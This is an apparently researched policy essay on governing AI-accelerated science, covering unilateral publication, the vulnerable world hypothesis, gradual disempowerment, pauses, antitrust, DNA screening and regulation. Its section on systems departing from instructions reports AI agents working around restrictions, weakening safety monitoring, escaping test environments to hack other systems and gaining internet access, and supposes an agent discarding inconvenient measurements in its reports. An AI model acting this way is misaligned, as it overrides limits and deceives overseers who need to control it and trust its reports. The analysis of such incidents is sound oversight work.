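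Giving every laboratory a veto would cause the opposite problem. If any of the five laboratories could block publication, and publication would do as much good as it did harm in the first example, the work would be published only 42% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, defends people who act without wider consent. Science owes a lot to them. Amodei mentions mRNA vaccines as an important discovery delayed by other scientists' lack of support, and a majority vote might have delayed it further. But a scientist who pursues an unpopular vaccine mostly risks their own career, while one who publishes a dangerous method puts everybody at risk and can't take it back. The second scientist has a much stronger reason to wait until others agree.

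Bostrom took the argument further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through metal between two sheets of glass. Among millions of people, somebody would have done it, and the goodwill of the rest would not have saved many cities.

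In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point become extremely likely to devastate civilisation, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with each other. Some technologies could do this without anyone intending harm. If carbon dioxide warmed the planet far more than it does, ordinary drivers could have ruined the climate before anybody had an alternative to petrol.

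Nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered technology that would, by default, destroy the civilisation that invented it. The fact that humanity hasn't invented one so far is only weak evidence that none exists, because if it had, there might be nobody left to consider the question. AI-accelerated research would produce new technologies faster, but it might also produce defences that made some of the most dangerous ones less harmful.

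The same arithmetic applies to benefits that need only one provider. If each of 50 organisations has a 5% chance of giving away a cheap way to make insulin, there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

### When the system departs from its instructions

A deployer with good intentions and no rivals could still fail because its AI does something it didn't intend. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. By the middle of that month, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. It later described two more in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

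Most of these cases did little damage, and the companies chose to publish them. We can't tell from the reports how often agents misbehave, because we would also need to know how many tasks they did and how carefully people checked. But even rare failures matter when agents do many tasks. An agent that departs from its instructions once in 10,000 tasks would seem very reliable, yet a company that gave such agents a million tasks would have about 100 failures.

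Amodei describes training an AI model as "more an art than a science", closer to growing something than to building it. He rejects the theory that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek control over people. He argues that models learn a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. But he thinks some of the strange behaviour that training produces will be persistent and destructive, and that this becomes more dangerous as models get more capable.

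King points out that the physical world doesn't set out to deceive researchers, though experiments may be hard to interpret. An agent's report of an experiment, however, might be deceptive. An agent told to find a better catalyst might discard the measurements that didn't fit, and its operators would learn of this only if they repeated the work. King also warns that AI Scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. An agent that controls laboratory robots could misunderstand an instruction and release a toxic gas before anyone reads its report.

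### Harm without a villain

People might lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes could reinforce each other. Companies that employ almost nobody could spend their profits on lobbying, and voters would have less power to resist once the government no longer needed their work or their taxes.

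People could lose the ability to direct science even if nobody who deployed AI intended it. A funder might let AI rank grant proposals because it is faster than a committee and slightly more accurate. Scientists would then let AI write the proposals, because it can predict which ones will rank highly. Journals would use AI referees, and students would stop learning to judge research because nobody would ask them to. Each decision could be sensible, but after 20 years, the director of an institute might not be able to explain why it studied one disease instead of another, or judge whether that was the right choice. Mathematicians already have proofs that no one can read without AI's help.

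People could ask obedient AI systems to warn them about this and help them stop it, but a warning is only useful if people can act on it together. A university that took its research decisions back from AI might fall behind those that didn't, just as the company that tests first loses money to its rival.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is thin, because no society has replaced most of its workers with machines. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments need little tax from citizens, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so governments don't always stop listening to people whose taxes they no longer need.

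### Where good intentions have worked

A deployer's goals can make a difference. For example, Google DeepMind made its database of predicted protein structures free for anyone to use, when it could have sold subscriptions. A university group published a similar but less accurate program at the same time as AlphaFold 2, so without DeepMind's decision biologists would probably still have had free predictions, but worse ones at first.

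The company behaved differently when more money was at stake. In May 2024 it announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to possible drugs, but it withheld the code and limited how many predictions outsiders could make. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to design drugs. After many scientists protested, Google DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. Within days, a single group at MIT largely undid that restriction by releasing Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies could also use for free.

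The race to sequence the human genome shows how much free release can matter. Around 2000, a public project put its sequences online immediately, while the company Celera charged for access to its own. Celera could charge for a gene only until the public project had sequenced it too, which took two years at most. The economist Heidi Williams reported in 2013 that Celera's genes led to 20% to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes that were always free.

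Amodei thinks deliberate choices matter more for AI's risks than for its benefits. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable because powerful market forces drive them, but that the risks are "not predetermined" and people can greatly change how likely they are. He gives this as one reason Anthropic talks more about risks.

He is right about benefits that people will pay for, because companies will look for profitable cancer drugs whoever runs them. But he says only that "many" benefits work this way, and antibiotics and free protein structures are among the exceptions. His claim about risks is true of people acting together but much less true of a single company. If 50 organisations are equally likely to release a dangerous virus, one company's caution removes about a fiftieth of the risk. The same company could provide a whole benefit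 by giving one discovery away, so a single deployer may achieve more by sharing discoveries than by being cautious.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei calls voluntary precautions "a no-brainer" but expects governments will also have to impose some rules, including on companies that doubt the risks.

### Intentions or incentives?

It can be hard to tell whether a deployer's intentions made any difference, because they often match its incentives. Fortune (2026) observes that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and controllable, which most business customers want. A company that cared only about profit might have taken the same precautions. A decision that loses money is better evidence of what a deployer wants, if the losses last long enough to rule out a publicity campaign.

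To judge how much a deployer's intentions matter, it helps to imagine someone else in the same job. If a different charity had paid for the MIT group's search for antibiotics, it might easily have asked for malaria drugs instead, and no competitor would have punished it. Intentions matter a great deal in cases like this, where the choice is mostly about what to research. An army whose enemy was using AI to design drones would probably still design drones under a different general. Incentives explain most of that outcome, although the general might still influence how carefully the army tested the drones.

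An AI company with a clear lead can more easily test for longer or refuse a dangerous request, but only until its rivals catch up. If it refuses to design viruses and its rivals need six months to build a comparable system, the refusal delays the danger by six months, unless they refuse too. That might be enough time to finish a vaccine, but only if somebody has decided to fund one.

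## Which governance choices could change the outcome?

Anyone who wants a vaccine ready before rivals copy a dangerous tool has to pay for it while the danger is still uncertain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought almost every attempt to control technology faced a version of this problem. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his 1980 remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built companies, careers and cities around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

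### The Collingridge dilemma

Cars are one of the cases Collingridge studied. Hardly anybody in 1900 could have guessed that sunlight would turn exhaust fumes into smog. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked this out around 1950 in Los Angeles, which already depended on cars. American carmakers didn't fit catalytic converters to most new models until 1975. If cars had spread ten times faster, the city might have had five years to discover the problem instead of fifty, although if science had also sped up, chemists might have found it sooner.

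The dilemma is real, but governments have sometimes managed it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of regulation, finds that they have coped fairly well when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant. They have also coped when a few competent organisations run the technology and build precautions into it, as in aviation, and when the danger comes from research that public funders can stop. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm and with technologies that are hard to define, among which the article includes AI.

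Existing regulation can handle some of the problems that AI-accelerated research produces. Chemical regulators, for example, know how to test a solvent whether or not AI designed it. But people could use a general research agent for almost anything, so a law about such agents would probably restrict too much or too little. Public funders also lose some of their control if research moves into companies.

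Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct and to keep several options open. A funder that pays for five different AI research systems can drop a harmful one more easily than a country whose laboratories all rely on one company's model.

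Better information would help too. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track whether automation is speeding up safety research as much as research on new capabilities. They also want governments to develop confidential reporting, which could include cases where AI systems subvert their developers' control. Collecting this information takes few resources and doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

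### Building the defence first

Even if people can't foresee all the harm a technology will do, they may be able to make sure that some protection arrives first. This is the aim of differential technological development, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest developing safety features, defences and substitutes sooner.

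Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives encryption as a clear example. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the codes that protect most internet traffic. Nobody is known to have built one. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers for codes that would resist such a machine, and they spent years attacking one another's proposals. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke a promising candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The institute published its first three standards in 2024, so a defence was available before any known machine could break the older codes.

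People still have to install new codes in time. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer. If a secret has to last x years and replacing the old codes takes y years, the computer must be at least x + y years away. A hospital that needs 20 years of privacy and 10 years to replace its systems has to start 30 years before a quantum computer arrives. The new standards came 30 years after Shor's discovery. At ten times the pace, the world would have had three years, which might be enough to invent new codes but not to install them in every bank and power station.

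This threat was also unusually easy to foresee. By contrast, Soviet military censors saw no use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work in the 1960s on how surfaces reflect radio waves. They let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design stealth bombers. Sandberg concludes that prediction works best when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, as with deliberately making a virus more contagious.

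A major practical advantage of funding a defence is that nobody else has to agree. If nine funders wrongly reject a good vaccine project, the tenth can still pay for it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for favouring defensive technologies in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. One of his reasons is that this doesn't require a central authority to decide what everybody may build.

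Faster science might favour defenders in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model in which large organisations have the latest technology and use it for protection, while small groups, including terrorists, get it T years later. If technology improves by a proportion g each year, the large organisations are ahead by a factor of (1 + g)^T. With growth of 1.25% a year and a lag of 20 years, they are 1.28 times as advanced. If science went ten times faster, 200 years of progress would fit into those 20 years, and they would be 12 times as advanced. In this model, slowing science would make people less safe because it would shrink the defenders' lead.

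The result changes if AI also helps the small groups. Suppose it gives them a fraction x of the capabilities they lack. The defenders' lead is then

1 / (x + (1 − x) / (1 + g)^T)

If x is one half, the lead falls from 12-fold to 1.8-fold. If the lag before new technology spreads also falls from 20 years to two, the lead returns to 1.28-fold even if AI gives the small groups no extra help. The model leaves out attacks by governments, but it suggests that the effect of acceleration on safety depends heavily on who can use the best research tools.

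Defences can also fail to provide safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on them because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Defenders may be worse off even if AI speeds up both sides equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models computer security when AI makes attackers and defenders four times faster. The number of unrepaired flaws at any moment stays the same, but there may be more successful attacks each year because everything happens faster.

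### Who may use the tools?

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory can therefore get help that Anthropic would refuse to a stranger, which is much better for science than refusing everybody.

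There is no public evidence on how many attacks this arrangement has prevented, and there may never be any, since people who abandon an attack rarely report it. Restricted access also protects less as other developers catch up, so it gives time to build defences but can't replace them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $250 in six years, if somebody has released a model that can do it.

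Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. A small university may find it harder to qualify than a famous one. Countries are vulnerable too, because access to the best AI is becoming part of their cyberdefence, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a foreign supplier or its government can withdraw that access.

Companies that make DNA to order control a later step, because someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs its genetic material. Many of these companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but the checks have been easy to evade. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's approval, it had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and received them from 36.

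AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembles anything on a list. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 worrying proteins. Existing software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and improved versions caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. This is a small example of differential development, because the software was improved before any known attack. But one careless supplier can sell what all the others refuse, and laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so the law probably has to require screening for the machines as well as the suppliers.

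### Slowing down

OpenAI paused some of its own AI development twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without a live connection, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

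A company can evidently pause and then resume with better precautions. But 11 days is a small sacrifice, so the episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and it reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But safety cases can become a formality. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. An AI company that writes its own safety cases and wants to release its model will also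 be tempted to assume that the model is safe.

A company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up, so some people in the industry want to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on pacing the frontier from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, and Amodei's essay *We must pace the frontier*. But American law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

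Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

They have some reason to be wary. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay devices that reduced exhaust pollution. Officially, the companies had been sharing research on cleaner cars. They settled the case without admitting guilt. A broad exemption could likewise help AI companies hold back a safer product or keep prices high.

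Governments can avoid this problem by requiring every company to run the same tests. In the earlier example of two companies with protein-design systems, this rule would leave both better off. But it wouldn't bind companies abroad, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that such rules would probably need international agreement to work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two other ways to make the fastest period less chaotic. A country with a long lead could slow down without losing it, though it might have to race to get that lead. Or developers could speed up AI research now, so that fewer easy improvements remain when AI starts to automate that research. This is possible in theory, but it would make the dangers arrive sooner, and a company that simply wanted to go faster could use the same argument.

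### Paying for what markets neglect

Governments and charities can also change the aims of AI-accelerated research. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, recommends that funders and companies share computing power and data with scientists, and mentions proposals for regional centres modelled on CERN. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme to share such resources in 2024, with companies donating some of the computing time. Free computing time lets academics choose questions that no company would pay for, but it doesn't ensure that they choose neglected ones. Scientists will also need training and usable tools, according to the Royal Society.

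Purchase commitments are more targeted. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if companies made suitable ones. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Critics say some of the vaccines were nearly finished when donors made the promise. This case is therefore better evidence that purchase commitments get medicines to people than that they lead to new research.

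England has tried something similar for antibiotics. Since 2022 its health service has paid up to £10 million a year (about $13 million) for each of two drugs, no matter how few doses doctors use. About eight buyers paying as much as England would close the gap between an average antibiotic's ten-year sales and its development cost, excluding manufacturing costs. AI can find candidate antibiotics cheaply, so contracts like these may now help patients more than another discovery grant would.

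Sharing benefits between countries could reduce the pressure to race. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a guaranteed 20% of the wealth from advanced AI is worth more to most people than a 20% chance of all of it. For example, if the value of wealth is proportional to its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2. They think the United States and China could in principle make a binding deal while neither knows which of them will win.

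Afterwards the winner would have little reason to keep its promise. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, Australia made the vaccine manufacturer CSL meet Australian needs before it exported doses that the United States had ordered. A promise to share something far more valuable would need much stronger guarantees. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help make such promises credible, but nobody has shown how.

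### What the law allows now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

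Those powers may not apply to the research itself. The act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and testing before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers think the act therefore doesn't cover the companies' tests. The testing exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a test that reaches other people's computers counts as real-world testing. The answer matters a great deal for AI-accelerated science, because some of its most striking results have come from models that companies had not released.

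American policy is harder to predict. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". But the government does restrict some research, such as work on mirror life, through its grants.

The US government has also penalised a company for setting limits of its own. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A deployer's power to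 restrict the use of its model may therefore depend on whether its government tolerates the restrictions.

### Who has to act?

| Aim | What one deployer or funder can do | What needs a state | What needs agreement among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences before threats | Pay for a vaccine or repair a screening program | Make banks and hospitals install new defences | Delay the matching weapon everywhere |
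| Safer access | Vet its own customers | Require every DNA supplier to screen orders | Stop customers from switching to a foreign supplier |
| A slower pace | Pause its own training | Require tests before any company releases a model | Slow down without handing the lead to somebody else |
| Neglected needs | Give away a discovery or computing time | Promise to buy medicines on a large scale | Share the gains between competing countries |

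The actions in the second column are available immediately. The defences and gifts among them keep much of their value even if nobody else joins in, but vetting and pauses lose theirs as soon as an unrestricted rival catches up. A government that doubts it can get an international agreement can therefore still act, but it should probably spend more on defences and purchases than on slowing its own companies.

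### What can wait for better AI?

Some problems may be easier to leave to future AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose preparing now for a problem if it will arrive, or the opportunity to solve it will disappear, before AI can help. They also propose preparing now if early work could make useful AI help available sooner or to more of the people who need it.

| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
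|---|---|---|
| Searching for drug molecules by hand | Yes, if AI will soon do it much faster | Later work would swamp the early effort |
| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few experts would be useful |
| Setting norms for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting precedents now |
| Agreeing to share power and wealth | No | A winner would have no reason to agree |
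| Giving officials secure access to AI | No | Changing procurement rules and training staff take years |
| Deciding whose orders AI should refuse | No | A president might give an unconstitutional order before anyone had settled the question |

The test is sensible, but it depends on knowing roughly which technologies will arrive first, and forecasters have been poor at predicting dates. It also depends on the later AI being trustworthy. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that little would be lost if much of the preparation turned out to be unnecessary, which is true of training civil servants but not of a rule that delays a medicine.

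Others object that early rules can be based on too little knowledge and then be hard to change. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for presuming that officials can define and contain risks in advance. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them later. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites early attempts to regulate the internet as overreach. American legislators also wrote bans on cloning and stem-cell research so clumsily that scientists could get around them with small changes of method.

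Numerical thresholds go out of date especially fast. A law that California passed in 2025 applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. The law's threshold, which was meant to identify the most powerful models, may already miss many of them.

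But waiting for certainty can be worse when harm spreads quickly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used share-trading program, where regulators may have to act before most of the damage occurs. Legislators can follow Collingridge's advice by giving a rule an expiry date or, as the European act does, letting a regulator change a threshold without a new law. California's law requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Permanent rules make more sense for outcomes that people could never reverse, such as the release of a mirror bacterium.

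### The cost of delay

Cancer killed about 9.7 million people in 2022. If Amodei is right that AI-accelerated science could reduce cancer deaths by 95%, delaying that result by a year could result in up to 9.2 million more deaths. The real figure would be lower, because new treatments take years to reach everyone. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September almost certainly didn't delay all cancer research by 11 days, since other companies kept working and clinical trials limit the speed of drug development more than AI does. If it had, the same assumptions would imply about 280,000 more deaths.

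A delay could still save lives on balance if it made a catastrophe less likely. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 9.2 million is 0.11% of them. By this crude measure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.11 percentage points. If the delay postponed cures for every cause of death, which together kill about 60 million people a year, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would make either threshold much lower. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so people who agree about the arithmetic can reasonably disagree about a pause.

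Delay also has diminishing returns. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year of work on AI safety might reduce the total risk, but waiting for centuries probably wouldn't. Eventually, each additional year of safety research would remove less risk than the delay added by giving people more time to invent another catastrophic technology.

Careful regulators have sometimes saved lives by waiting. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. By the end of 1961 doctors realised that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

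Kelsey held up a single drug, and patients could take other sedatives. Restrictions on research tools are harder to keep that narrow. Anthropic's block on protein design, for example, also affected biologists trying to make ordinary medicines.
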